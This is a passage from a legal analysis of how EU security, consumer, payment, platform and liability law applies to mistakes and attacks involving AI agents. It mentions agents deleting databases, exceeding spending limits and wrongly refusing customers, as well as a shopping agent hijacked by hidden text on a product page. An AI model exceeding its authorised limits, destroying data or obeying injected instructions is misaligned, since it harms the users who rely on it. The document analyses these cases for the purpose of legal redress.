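| Tuesday 9:00 | Early warning, if the CRA applies | National incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | CRA: 24 hours |
| Thursday 9:00 | Breach notification | Data protection authority | GDPR: 72 hours |
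| Thursday 9:00 | Fuller notification, if the CRA applies | National incident response team and ENISA | CRA: 72 hours |
| Thursday 17:00 | Intermediate report | Financial supervisor | DORA: 72 hours after the initial notification |
| 14 days after a fix is available | Final report, if the CRA applies | National incident response team and ENISA | CRA |
| One month after the intermediate report | Final report | Financial supervisor | DORA |
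| Without undue delay | Warning to customers | The 2,000 account holders | GDPR and DORA |

The CRA rows apply only if the agent is part of the bank's installed app and the fraudsters exploited a vulnerability in it. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. An agent that accepts typed text as proof of identity seems to have one. If the fraudsters had used forged passports good enough to fool a bank clerk, it would be harder to call the product flawed. *Cyber Resilience Act*, a practical guide by the company noze, also gives the 24-hour, 72-hour and 14-day windows.

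The underlying weakness may lie in a language model that the bank bought from another firm. For components in general, the Commission's guidance requires a manufacturer to report a flaw only if attackers exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. The manufacturer must still deal with the flaw and tell the component's maker. If a model counts as a component, each company that uses it would report only attacks on its own products, and other users would depend on the model's developer to warn them.

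The bank also needs evidence of when the reporting period began. The Commission considers a manufacturer aware of a problem once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty, a test that Orrick notes is based on the one for data breaches under the GDPR. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, ENISA's new reporting platform does not record the moment of awareness, so companies have to document it themselves. Time before that moment doesn't count, so under a rule like this, the six weeks or so that Meta took to discover the misuse of its Instagram recovery tool would not have made its report late.

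The AI Act does not require an additional report, because the agent is not high-risk. Whether customers get stolen money back depends on payment law, not on these reports.

### The same attack on a small shop

A shop with eight employees sells garden furniture through its website. It rents the same recovery agent, which gives fraudsters access to 2,000 customer accounts containing names, addresses and past orders. DORA does not apply because the shop isn't a financial firm. NIS2 does not apply because the shop sells its own goods rather than running an online marketplace, and it would be too small anyway. Customers use the shop and the agent through a browser, which normally keeps both out of the CRA.

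That leaves the GDPR, under which the shop has until Thursday at 9:00 to notify the data protection authority. It also has to warn customers if the risk to them is high, as it probably is if the fraudsters can order with stored cards. Under the Commission's proposal, the shop would have to notify the authority only if the risk was high, and would have until Friday at 9:00 to do so.

The agent's vendor may have to file more reports than the shop. NIS2 counts software sold over the internet as a cloud computing service, so a vendor with 60 staff could have to send an early warning within 24 hours, though one with 20 staff normally would not. So DLA Piper's point that other laws cover online services doesn't hold for a small vendor with customers outside finance. Its agent can control the accounts of hundreds of small shops, and of these four laws only the GDPR governs its security.

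### Mistakes without an attacker

Security law covers some of an agent's own mistakes. NIS2 takes an "all-hazards approach", which includes system failures and human error. If agent E wipes the configuration of a telecoms network and 200,000 people lose their connection, the operator has to report it, although the AI Act's rules on critical infrastructure probably wouldn't cover it. A data breach under the GDPR can be accidental, so an agent can also cause one by deleting patient records or sending one customer's bills to another.

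The laws are less clear about cases where the systems work and the decision is wrong. Suppose agent A misreads a payment, records that a customer hasn't paid, and cuts off her line. The argument that this is a security incident depends on the word "integrity", which appears in all four laws. The international standard ISO/IEC 27000 defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, and the customer's record is inaccurate.

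But the GDPR treats accuracy as a separate principle from integrity, which it links to protection against unauthorised processing and accidental loss, destruction or damage. It also defines a personal data breach as a breach of security, and Agent A had permission to change the record and no safeguard failed. Under NIS2, one household's lost connection isn't a severe disruption, although the directive also treats an incident as significant if it causes considerable damage to other people. A fault that disconnected 30,000 paying customers overnight would very likely be an incident. A single misjudged case almost certainly isn't, and hundreds of separate misjudgements over a year may never look like one event.

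DORA's definition of "resilience" offers a little more, since it includes a financial firm's ability to keep providing services and maintain "their quality". Article 7 also requires systems with enough capacity to process data accurately. A supervisor could reasonably use these provisions to ask an insurer how often agent C misreads hospital bills. However, Article 7 is mainly about capacity, and an event is reportable only if it compromises the security of the firm's systems. DORA also gives the patient whose bill the agent refused no right to a new decision.

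Article 15 of the AI Act requires both accuracy and security of high-risk systems and lists them separately, which also suggests that lawmakers distinguish between them. For other agents, the four security laws impose much of the security requirement but very little of the accuracy requirement.

None of these readings covers unfairness. An agent that consistently gives customers with foreign names less time to pay can be secure, available and faithful to its data, so its operator would have no incident to report.

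Agent B shows how this affects a company's incentives. The platform faces deadlines, regulators and angry customers if the agent lets thieves into 2,000 accounts, but has nothing to report if it wrongly refuses 2,000 owners. Those owners can't reach their data, but the data protection authorities' guidelines on breaches treat data as lost when it is the company that no longer controls or can reach it. If Article 22 of the GDPR applies, each refused owner can ask for a human to intervene in their own case. A platform that tightens its agent after an attack will therefore have fewer breaches to report, and security law won't require it to count the owners it turns away.

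## Consumer, payment, platform and liability law

When agent A wrongly refuses a customer's refund or agent B wrongly turns away an account's owner, consumer, payment, platform and liability law, rather than security law, determines whether they get the money or the account back. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules without AI agents in mind, and none of them depends on the AI Act's risk categories.

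### Refused refunds and careless promises

If the phone company charged a customer twice, it still owes her the €38 even if agent A refuses to refund it. She can claim the money under her contract, go to an ombudsman or sue, and a court will look at the invoices rather than the agent's conclusions about them.

Few people sue over €38, but a customer who pays by direct debit can get the money back through her bank. The European Union's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) lets a payer request a refund of a euro direct debit within eight weeks without giving a reason, unless her contract with the bank validly excludes this. The bank has ten business days to respond. She doesn't have to persuade the agent, but it may then treat the bill as unpaid and start the process of cutting off her line.

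National contract law decides whether a company has to keep a promise its agent made. In the best-known ruling on a chatbot, a tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, ordered Air Canada in 2024 to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, to a passenger whom its chatbot had wrongly told that a bereavement discount could be claimed after the flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

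European courts have long attributed automated messages to the company that sends them, but they sometimes let the company back out of the resulting contract. In 2005, Germany's Federal Court of Justice let an online shop rescind a laptop sale for mistake. The shop had offered the laptop for €245 instead of €2,650 because its software had transferred the wrong price, and its system had confirmed a customer's order.

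A company would find it harder to rescind a contract if its agent offered a bad bargain without any technical fault. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes one such agent, Anthropic's model Claude, which lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5 while running a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters. German law doesn't normally let a seller rescind merely because it reasoned badly, and the same probably applies when the seller leaves the reasoning to an agent. A customer who knew that the offer was a mistake is in a weaker position.

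### Misleading and obstructive agents

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) prohibits traders from misleading consumers before, during or after a sale. False information breaches this rule if it is likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, including a decision about whether to use a contractual right.

A single wrong answer can breach the directive. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company told a customer the wrong end date for the period his bill covered. He timed his cancellation accordingly and was billed for extra weeks. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that this was a misleading practice even though it affected only one person, the company hadn't intended it, the sum was small and he could have found the right date himself.

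That ruling fits agent A well. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that she can leave her contract for free, costing her €300, the AI Act's ban on manipulation probably does not apply, but the UCPD probably does. Since May 2022, the directive has required member states to give consumers harmed by unfair practices effective remedies, including compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or an end to the contract. She has to prove what the agent told her, so she should save the conversation.

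The directive also requires courts to consider whether a trader put up onerous or disproportionate barriers when a consumer tried to use her rights, such as the right to end a contract. An agent that keeps returning a customer to the same menu when she asks to cancel could be such a barrier. The directive specifically bans insurers from demanding irrelevant documents, or systematically ignoring relevant letters, in order to discourage claims. If agent C asks a policyholder for the same hospital invoice five times, it may look like that practice, but the ban is hard to apply to a malfunction because it covers only conduct meant to discourage claims.

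### When the faulty service is itself digital

Directive 2019/770 gives consumers remedies when digital content or services do not work as the contract promised or as people can reasonably expect. The trader must first fix the problem, free of charge and within a reasonable time. If it does not, the consumer can end the contract or, for a paid service, get a price reduction. The directive also applies to most services provided in exchange for personal data, so it normally covers free social media accounts.

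It helps the customers of agents A and C very little, because it excludes phone and internet contracts and financial services, including insurance. It does cover e-mail and social media accounts, so the man whom agent B locks out of the account he has had since 2009 can argue that a service he can't open does not conform to the contract. For a continuous service, the provider has to prove that the service conforms. But the provider will say that it refused a stranger, and the man will still have to convince a court that he is the owner. If he ends the contract, he can retrieve the content he created, but not his e-mail address.

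Agent D is itself a digital service, so its user has these remedies against its provider. A sentence in the terms such as "the assistant can make mistakes" does not remove them. The provider can depart from what consumers may reasonably expect only if it specifically tells the consumer about the departure and the consumer expressly and separately accepts it. National law still governs damages for losses that the fault causes, and these damages matter most when an agent spends money.

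### Disconnected phones and electricity

The European Electronic Communications Code, a 2018 directive, is more useful to phone and internet customers than general consumer law. Its annex on unpaid bills calls for proportionate, published measures and a warning before any disconnection. Except in cases of fraud or persistent late payment, the company should cut off only the unpaid service, as far as technically feasible. Member states may also allow a period in which customers can still make free calls, such as emergency calls.

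In Germany, a provider may block a consumer's phone for late payment only if she owes at least €100 and the provider warned her in writing at least two weeks earlier. Sums she has disputed on time and with plausible reasons do not count towards the €100. A provider therefore breaks the law if its AI agent misreads a payment and cuts off a customer who owes nothing, or if the agent correctly finds a debt of €60 and cuts the customer off. The customer can demand reconnection. Consumers can also claim fixed compensation when a fault cuts them off completely, at €5 or more a day from the third day and €10 or more a day from the fifth. A company might argue, however, that a deliberate disconnection is not a fault.

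EU law protects electricity customers from disconnection more strongly than it protects phone customers. Electricity suppliers must tell households in good time about alternatives to disconnection, such as payment plans. Under a 2024 amendment, member states must fully protect vulnerable customers and those in energy poverty from disconnection, and suppliers may not disconnect customers over a matter they have a pending complaint about. An electricity company's agent therefore has to check for open complaints before disconnecting a customer. A phone company's agent has no such general duty under EU law, which is hard to justify when a household needs its connection to receive security codes from the bank.

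### The right to speak to an employee

EU law contains no general right to reach a person in customer service, but the GDPR provides a right to human intervention in automated decisions with significant effects. Directive 2023/2673, which member states have had to apply since 19 June 2026, adds one for financial services sold at a distance. If a bank or insurer uses online tools such as chatbots, consumers can ask for human intervention before they sign and, "in justified cases", afterwards.

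The directive doesn't define a justified case. An unexplained refusal of a claim looks like one, but the right is part of the rules on explaining contracts, so the employee may owe the policyholder an explanation but not a new decision. The right may also not apply where more specific EU laws, such as those on insurance sales, have their own rules on explanations. A policyholder who wants agent C's refusal overturned is better off relying on the GDPR, if it applies.

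Spain has gone further with Law 10/2025 on customer service, adopted in December 2025. The law covers large companies and suppliers of basic services such as energy, water and telecoms. Customers have the right to speak to a person on request, and the company can't make an automated system its only channel. Companies had until late December 2026 to adapt. Agent A could still answer first in Spain, but the phone company would need enough employees to speak to customers who ask for a person, and those employees could still agree with the agent.

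On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the UCPD with a directly applicable regulation and add nearly twenty obligations (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). It would ban any trader from running online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The similar ban in force today covers only online platforms and leaves out practices that the UCPD or the GDPR already governs. The Commission could enforce the new rules itself against widespread infringements, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

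Inventing an exit fee already counts as misleading people under current law, so for agents that do this, the proposed Digital Fairness Act would mainly strengthen enforcement. If "online interface" includes a chat with an agent, the proposal's new ban could also cover agents that wear people down without telling them anything false. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal can protect consumers well where AI agents are involved. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

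### Stolen money and blocked payments

Payment law offers the quickest remedy for someone who has lost money. Under PSD2, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. If she did not, her bank must refund her by the end of the next business day after she reports it, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and tells the national authority so in writing. She must report the payment without undue delay and within 13 months.

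The bank whose recovery agent let fraudsters into 2,000 accounts has to refund any transfers the fraudsters made. Customers may have to bear up to €50 of the loss when somebody misuses their card or login details, but nothing if they couldn't have noticed the misuse beforehand. They also bear nothing if the bank's staff or a company it outsourced the work to caused the loss, and a vendor running the recovery agent would normally count as such a company. The bank can try to recover the money from the vendor under their contract, but customers don't have to wait for that.

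The European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed in a published answer that the €50 limit does not apply if the payer was grossly negligent, for example in protecting her password. It is an open question whether a person who gives her banking password to a shopping agent is grossly negligent. PSD2 requires her to take all reasonable steps to keep it safe. If her bank had told her never to share it, a court may well decide that a well-known company's agent was not a safe place for it, though many people would think it was.

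PSD2 also limits what a bank's fraud-blocking agent can do. If the agent refuses a payment, the bank must tell the customer and, where possible, give the reasons and explain how to correct a factual mistake. If the agent blocks a card, the bank must tell the customer why, either before or immediately afterwards, and lift the block when the reason no longer exists. Security concerns or other laws can justify withholding this information. Customers can therefore usually find out why a payment was stopped, but whether they can recover resulting losses, such as a late fee on rent, depends on national contract law.

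### Payments the user's own agent makes

Liability is harder to assign when an agent spends its user's money. If agent D shows the user her basket and she approves the payment in her bank's app, she has authorised the payment even if she overlooked 72 eggs in the basket, so the bank owes her nothing.

When a customer starts an electronic payment, EU law generally requires strong customer authentication, which Taylor Wessing's *Agentic AI in payments* (2026) describes as proof from two of three categories: something the customer knows, has or is. A password and a fingerprint would be enough. Many people will want an agent precisely to avoid this step. For online purchases, the proof must also relate to a specific amount and payee, and a person who tells an agent on Monday to find running shoes by Friday doesn't yet know either. The law firm Freshfields (2026) lists strong customer authentication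 among its regulatory concerns about agents.

Banks and agent providers have some ways to avoid a fresh check on every payment. The user could authenticate once, when setting up the agent, and let it buy alone afterwards, or list certain shops as trusted so that payments to them need no further check. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation*, which discusses the very similar British rules, stresses that such a design has to satisfy the authentication requirement in substance as well as form. Shops already charge subscriptions without a fresh check each month, but Grabowski and Costea (2026), in *Selected European law challenges related to the use of artificial intelligence*, argue that an agent's payments are different because the shop starts a subscription payment.

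PSD2 allows consent to a series of payments in whatever form the payer and the bank have agreed, and Taylor Wessing concludes that a contract can generally allow for the arrangement. The payer and the bank may also agree spending limits. Suppose the arrangement is valid and the user lets agent D spend up to €1,000 a month. As far as the bank can tell, a €900 purchase is within what she allowed, even if she told the agent, but not the bank, that it could spend no more than €90.

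The bank can argue that it can't check instructions it never receives, and that it would otherwise have to cover the losses from every agent's misjudgement. The user can argue that consent has to cover the actual payment, and that she never consented to this one. PSD2 makes the bank prove that a disputed payment was authentic, and a record that somebody used the card isn't necessarily enough. Osborne Clarke expects disputes to depend on whether the user authorised the particular payee, amount and timing, and whether anyone can prove it. The bank will probably win if the user agreed to a broad limit, and lose if the agent exceeded it or paid a type of shop that she had excluded in the bank's settings.

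Under PSD2, a payer can also get back some authorised payments that a shop initiates or that go through it, as card payments generally do. This applies if she hadn't approved an exact amount and the sum exceeded what she could reasonably have expected, given her past spending, her contract and the circumstances. She has eight weeks to claim, and the bank can require her to prove both conditions. A user whose agent usually spends €60 a week on groceries and suddenly spends €900 has a decent case, but a weak one if she recently raised the limit to €1,000. The rule fits cases such as a car rental company later charging more than the customer expected, but it is uncertain how far courts would extend it to mistakes by the buyer's own agent.

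Grabowski and Costea argue that an agent that starts transfers directly from the user's bank account may be providing a payment initiation service, which needs a licence, and the law firm Ashurst raises the same question. A licensed provider may not change the amount, the payee or any other feature of the payment. If it makes an unauthorised payment, the user's bank refunds her first and then claims the money from the provider, which must prove that the fault was not on its side. A user is therefore safer with a licensed agent than with one that types in her card number.

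A fraudster can also hijack agent D with hidden text on a product page, so that it pays him the €900 meant for the shop. If the user consented only to payments to a fixed list of shops, she did not authorise this one, and the bank has to refund €900, or €850 if she has to bear the first €50. If she was grossly negligent, she gets nothing. If she let the agent pay anybody, the bank will argue that she authorised the payment, so giving the agent broader permission reduces her protection.

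The Payment Services Regulation, which is due to replace much of PSD2, was not yet law in early November. The European Parliament's economic committee approved the agreed text in May (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). The Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, but Parliament still had to vote at second reading (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force (Mondaq, *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*), so PSD2 will govern agents' payments until at least the autumn of 2028.

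The new texts may not make the law much clearer. ECIJA's *Consent, responsibility and algorithms* notes that they do not expressly address purchases in which a machine makes the whole decision. The agreed text would require banks to refund customers deceived by a fraudster posing as the bank. It's unclear whether customers would get a refund if the fraudster deceived their AI agent instead.

### Suspended accounts and lock-outs

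The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online intermediaries, including social networks, marketplaces and hosting companies. It protects companies as well as people, so a bakery that trades as a limited company can rely on it, although the bakery has no rights under the GDPR.

When a hosting company suspends or closes an account, Article 17 of the DSA requires it to state the facts it relied on, the law or term the user allegedly broke, whether it used automated means, and how to challenge the decision. Under Article 20, an online platform must also give the user at least six months to complain, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform can't decide them solely by automated means. Small companies are exempt from Article 20.

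In the EU, Jasmine Ault, whose appeal in Toronto failed within minutes, would have had a right to a complaint procedure with real staff involvement. If the platform still refused, she could have gone to a certified dispute settlement body. The platform must cooperate with that body in good faith but does not have to accept its decision.

These rights apply only if the platform restricted the account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms, which leaves out many lock-outs:

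| Why the owner can't get in | Do Articles 17 and 20 apply? |
|---|---|
| The platform's AI wrongly finds that a post broke its rules and closes the account | Yes |
| The platform closes a hacked account because the thief posted illegal content | Yes, although the owner did nothing wrong |
| The platform freezes the account because a new login looks like a theft | Arguable; it may rely on its terms or only on security |
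| Agent B isn't convinced that the person is the owner | Probably not; the account itself remains open |
| A thief changed the password | No; the platform has decided nothing |

An owner's objection that he is equally locked out in every row will probably fail for agent B. The DSA's definition of content moderation does include measures that affect a user's ability to post, such as suspending an account. But Article 17 clearly requires reasons only for restrictions based on illegal content or a breach of the platform's terms, and a platform that blocks an owner because it takes him for a thief is acting on neither ground.

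Article 12 of the DSA may help him more, because it doesn't depend on the reason for the lock-out. It requires intermediaries to give users a way to contact them that does not rely solely on automated tools. In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court held that the social network X had breached both Article 12 and Article 17 after it limited the visibility of a user's account and answered his questions with standard messages. A platform whose locked-out users can reach only agent B risks the same result. Article 12 doesn't entitle users to get their accounts back, but an employee who looks properly at the case may well restore the account.

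E-mail services are not online platforms under the DSA, so the man with the e-mail account from 2009 has no right to an Article 20 complaint, even if the provider closes the account for a breach of its terms. When a platform gives reasons for a decision, it sends them to the contact details it has on file, so a thief who has changed the e-mail address will receive them instead of the account holder.

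### Defective software

The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, without proof of fault. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Unlike the 1985 directive it replaces, it expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether the user installs it or reaches it over the internet. People can't normally rely on a directive in a claim against a private company, so they may have to wait if their country is late in passing the law that implements it.

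Under the revised Product Liability Directive, manufacturers have to pay for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property other than the product itself, and for the destruction or corruption of data. The directive removes the old €500 threshold and caps on liability. It does not cover pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any injury or damage to property or data. Privacy breaches and discrimination don't trigger liability on their own.

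Most wrong actions by agents A, B and C therefore fall outside it, because a refused refund, an unpaid hospital bill and a wrongful credit decision cause pure economic loss. If agent A cuts off a line that a medical alarm depends on, and the customer dies because nobody receives the alarm, her family may have a claim against the software firm. A permanent lock-out from an e-mail account is harder to classify. The owner has in practice lost 17 years of e-mails, but data that still exist on the provider's servers are not obviously "destroyed". He would have a stronger claim if the provider later deleted the account.

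Agent E destroys data more often than the others, but the directive usually doesn't cover that data. Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and it excludes data used for professional purposes. PocketOS, whose database a coding agent wiped, could not claim under it, and neither could the producers of the Swedish TV show. They have to rely on their contracts, which often limit how much the software firm has to pay.

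A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume a defect or link that the claimant shows is likely. These presumptions matter for agents because an agent may not repeat its mistake when an expert tests it.

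In 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims under national law easier and so help with losses that product liability leaves out. It announced the withdrawal of the proposal in February 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have helped victims of agents that are not high-risk only a little. Its right to evidence covered only high-risk systems. For other systems, courts would have presumed that the fault caused the harm only where this was excessively difficult to prove, and they would not have presumed the fault itself.

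### A €900 purchase and €900 of lost data

Suppose a user asks agent D to buy a coffee machine for no more than €150. The agent misreads a discount and buys one for €900 with her stored card. She had agreed with her bank that the agent could spend up to €1,000 a month, so the bank will probably treat the payment as authorised.

A consumer whose AI agent places an order she didn't intend probably has a contract with the shop if the shop had no reason to doubt the order. EU law has no rule on this, but the UN's 2024 model law on automated contracting, which countries are free to adopt, supports the same conclusion. It generally attributes an automated action to the person who uses the system. The other party can rely on that action unless it knew or should have known that the person could not reasonably have expected it.

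Her best remedy is the ordinary right to withdraw from online purchases, which applies even though the contract is valid. She has 14 days from delivery and doesn't need to give a reason. If sending the machine back costs €15, she recovers €900 and loses €15. If she has made coffee with it for a week, the shop may deduct the loss in value, and a €200 deduction would leave her €215 out of pocket. Since June 2026, shops have had to provide a withdrawal function on their websites, which she could have the agent use.

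The right of withdrawal excludes accommodation, catering and leisure services for a specific date, so she could not withdraw if agent D had booked a non-refundable hotel room for €900. The same exclusion would probably cover the restaurant booking behind the $200 no-show fee that the assistant Instinct incurred. She would have to claim against the agent's provider under their contract. If she pays €20 a month for the agent, a price reduction is worth at most €20 for that month, so she needs damages under national law. For that, she usually has to show that the provider was at fault, or at least answer its claim that it wasn't. The provider's terms may limit its liability, but courts can strike out limits that are unfair to consumers.

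Suppose the agent buys the right machine and files the receipt on a consumer's computer, but also deletes a folder of her family photographs. A specialist charges €900 to recover them. This loss falls under product liability law and doesn't involve the shop or the bank. If the agent reached the market after 9 December 2026 and she can show that it was defective, its manufacturer owes her the full €900. The manufacturer's terms cannot exclude this liability.

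| Who might pay | €900 coffee machine | €900 hotel room | €900 to recover photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | €900, if she returns it in time | €0 | €0 |
| Bank, if she authorised the payment | €0, barring an unexpected amount | €0, barring an unexpected amount | €0 |
| Bank, if she didn't | €900 | €900 | €0 |
| Agent's provider, under the contract | Return costs, possibly | Up to €900, under national law | Up to €900, under national law |
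| Agent's manufacturer, under product liability | €0 | €0 | €900 |

Small changes in the facts could reduce or eliminate the last figure. She gets nothing if she has a free backup, because she has lost no money. She also gets nothing if she uses the photographs for freelance work, because the directive excludes data used professionally, even if it is also used privately. If the specialist can't recover the photographs, she may receive less than if he can, because family photographs rarely have a market price and national law decides whether she can claim for losing something irreplaceable.

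## Remaining gaps and the case for extending the list

The table lists one ordinary mistake by each of the five agents, along with the laws that might apply. None of the mistakes involves an attacker, because security and payment law deal with attacks much better than with errors.

| Mistake | High-risk under the AI Act? | GDPR limits on automated decisions? | Reportable under security law? | Main remedy | What remains uncovered |
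|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disconnects a phone customer who has paid | Probably, if it judges whether she will pay; otherwise probably not | Yes | Not for a single case | Reconnection | Income she loses in the meantime, in some countries |
| B turns away an account's owner | No | Probably, if the refusal lasts | No | Human review | Any duty to count wrongly refused owners |
| C refuses a valid private health claim | No, under the draft guidelines | Yes, if the loss is large | No, barring a system fault | A claim under the policy | Treatment the patient misses while she argues |
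| D books the wrong hotel room | No | Only against the agent's provider | No | Damages from the agent's provider | The price, if she can't prove fault |
| E deletes a small company's database | No, unless it has a safety task | No | Sometimes, for example if personal data are lost | The contract with the vendor | Losses above the contract's liability limit |

Every row has a remedy, so an agent outside the high-risk category is far from unregulated. But the remedies leave five gaps, some of which matter less than they first appear.

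### Losses without an attacker

Suppose agent A cuts off the phone line of a cleaner who has paid her bill and gets her jobs by phone. It takes her four days to get the line back, and she loses €600 in work. The phone company has to reconnect her, and in Germany she might also get about €10 in fixed compensation. Whether she can recover the €600 depends on national contract law. Product liability law doesn't help, because she has lost only money. She can claim compensation under the GDPR if the company broke it, for example by denying her a human review. But a company can follow the GDPR's rules on automated decisions and still decide wrongly.

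People can therefore usually get back what a company already owed them, but they can't always recover the losses the mistake caused. The cleaner would be in the same position if a clerk had made the mistake, but one badly worded instruction to an agent can disconnect thousands of people before anybody notices.

### Businesses as victims

A bakery that trades as a limited company can't rely on the GDPR's limits on automated decisions, the right to withdraw from online purchases, or the new product liability rules. It has some rights against online platforms under the Digital Services Act, which also protects companies, and under a 2019 regulation that requires marketplaces to give business sellers reasons, and usually 30 days' notice, before closing their accounts. The Commission has proposed repealing the 2019 regulation. The bakery mostly has to rely on its contract in a dispute with a phone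 company or an IT vendor.

Extending Annex III would do little to prevent the losses AI agents cause businesses. The Commission can add a use only if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, and losing a customer database rarely does. Businesses can also insure themselves and keep backups where the agent can't reach them. Small firms often have to accept a vendor's standard terms, but that is a problem of contract law, and some countries, including Germany, already let courts strike out unfair terms in contracts between businesses.

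### Small losses that nobody contests

Suppose agent A handles a million refund requests a year and wrongly refuses 1% of them, each worth €38. The company withholds €380,000 that it owes its customers. If one in 20 of those customers persists and gets the money back, the company returns €19,000 and keeps €361,000.

Each refusal is too small to count as a significant effect under the GDPR, and no system has failed. Consumer law applies in principle, because an agent that wrongly tells a customer she was charged only once has arguably misled her. Consumer organisations can also bring collective actions under EU law. But someone must first spot a pattern across 10,000 refusals, and only the company has the records.

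Consumer organisations can enforce the AI Act through collective actions. If agent A were high-risk, an organisation could, for example, sue the provider for failing to build in logging, without proving each customer's loss.

### Chains of agents

Suppose a user asks agent D for a hotel room on 3 May. Agent D sends "03/05" to a travel company's agent, which passes the date to the hotel's agent. The hotel's agent then books a non-refundable room for 5 March. Each company's records show that its agent did roughly what the previous one asked.

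The user has a contract with agent D's provider and another with the hotel or the travel company, so she has somebody to sue, but it is hard for her to prove where the mistake happened. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", in which no participant has complete information. They point out that the firms that make the tools an agent uses are often neither model providers nor AI system providers, so the AI Act barely applies to them.

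The Commission's rule that linked agents can count as one system doesn't make agents that book hotels high-risk, because booking a hotel isn't a listed purpose. Even for high-risk systems, the Act relies mainly on contracts between the provider and its suppliers to pass information between firms. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this will be enough for agents, and suggest that the AI Office or another central body should pool what different companies report.

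### No duty to test or log before release

No law in the table requires a company to measure its agent's error rate before the agent starts to act on customers. Some come close. The GDPR requires an impact assessment for many such agents, DORA requires insurers to test their IT systems, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires security testing of installed products. But a company could comply with all three without measuring how many paying customers its agent would disconnect.

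This gap makes the others worse. The cleaner needs the agent's log to prove her case, the consumer organisation needs thousands of logs, and the hotel guest needs logs from three companies. High-risk status would fill this gap more directly than the others, since Articles 9 to 15 require testing, logging and human oversight. This gap is therefore the main argument for extending the list.

### How the Commission can extend the list

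Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to Annex III, or modify the existing ones, by delegated act, a form of legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. The use must fall in one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed.

Article 7(2) lists eleven criteria for comparing the risks, including how widely people use the system, how autonomously it acts, how far those affected depend on the outcome, whether they can reverse it, and whether existing law already provides redress. An agent's autonomy therefore counts in deciding whether its use belongs on the list, though it doesn't affect whether the agent is on the list today.

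A proposal to add "AI agents" would fail at once, because Annex III lists uses and the Act doesn't define an agent. A workable proposal would add a use to area 5, such as refusing, suspending or ending an essential private service for an individual, or deciding a claim under a health insurance policy. It would cover agent A's disconnections and agent C's health claims, and perhaps agent B if e-mail counts as essential. The argument for it has four premises:

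1. The harm is at least as great as that of uses already on the list.
2. The use lies in one of the eight areas.
3. Other law doesn't already deal with the harm.
4. The high-risk duties would reduce it.

The first two are legal conditions, and the third reflects one of the criteria. Article 7 doesn't mention the fourth, but listing a use is pointless if the duties don't help.

### The Commission's first review

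Most of the official evidence on the first three premises is in the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). *Article 112* requires the Commission to assess each year whether Annex III needs changes. The Commission missed the first deadline, in August 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*), and adopted the review on 20 May 2026, a day after publishing the draft guidelines.

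The Commission first asked the member states whether Annex III needed amending. Many of those at the meetings saw no need, and seven confirmed this in writing. They generally considered changes premature because the high-risk rules didn't apply yet and the guidelines on them hadn't been issued.

The Commission held a public consultation in June and July 2025, which drew 547 responses. About 20% of respondents suggested additions or other changes to the list. Not all of the other 80% necessarily support the current list, since the Commission counted respondents who skipped the question as satisfied. The respondents included 150 companies and only five consumer organisations.

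Many of the suggestions concerned area 5. Stakeholders said that eligibility checks for private services such as telecoms and utilities were "not clearly covered", and that point 5(c) left out motor, home and other insurance. Some wanted AI for debt collection on the list because energy, telecoms and financial companies increasingly use it. Others wanted the critical infrastructure point to cover systems that keep services running, in addition to safety components, which could bring some versions of agent E onto the list.

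The Commission neither adopted nor rejected these suggestions. It promised to monitor all of area 5, particularly cases that no listed use covers, and to gather data on actual harm. It also promised to monitor how companies use AI to collect debts from vulnerable consumers.

Finally, the Commission examined 3,791 incidents recorded in an OECD database between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws. About 30% deserved a closer look, and a third of those, or roughly 380, probably fell within the eight areas of Annex III. Many of these already matched a listed use. Political disinformation was the only group the Commission flagged as falling within an area but not clearly matching a listed use.

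The second review is due in 2026 and had not appeared by early December.

### Premise 1: the harm is as great

An agent that disconnects a customer's phone line is closely comparable to a credit scoring system. Annex III covers credit scoring because a bad score can keep someone from getting a loan, a flat or a phone contract. Cutting off an existing line has the same effect on a person who already depends on it. Agents that handle health insurance claims are also comparable to a listed use, since Annex III already covers setting health insurance premiums.

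The European Commission decided that AI cameras that catch traffic offenders were less risky than the police uses on the high-risk list, mainly because administrative offences have milder consequences than crimes. For a similar reason, a wrongly refused €38 refund or an order of 72 unwanted eggs would not meet the standard for adding a use to the list.

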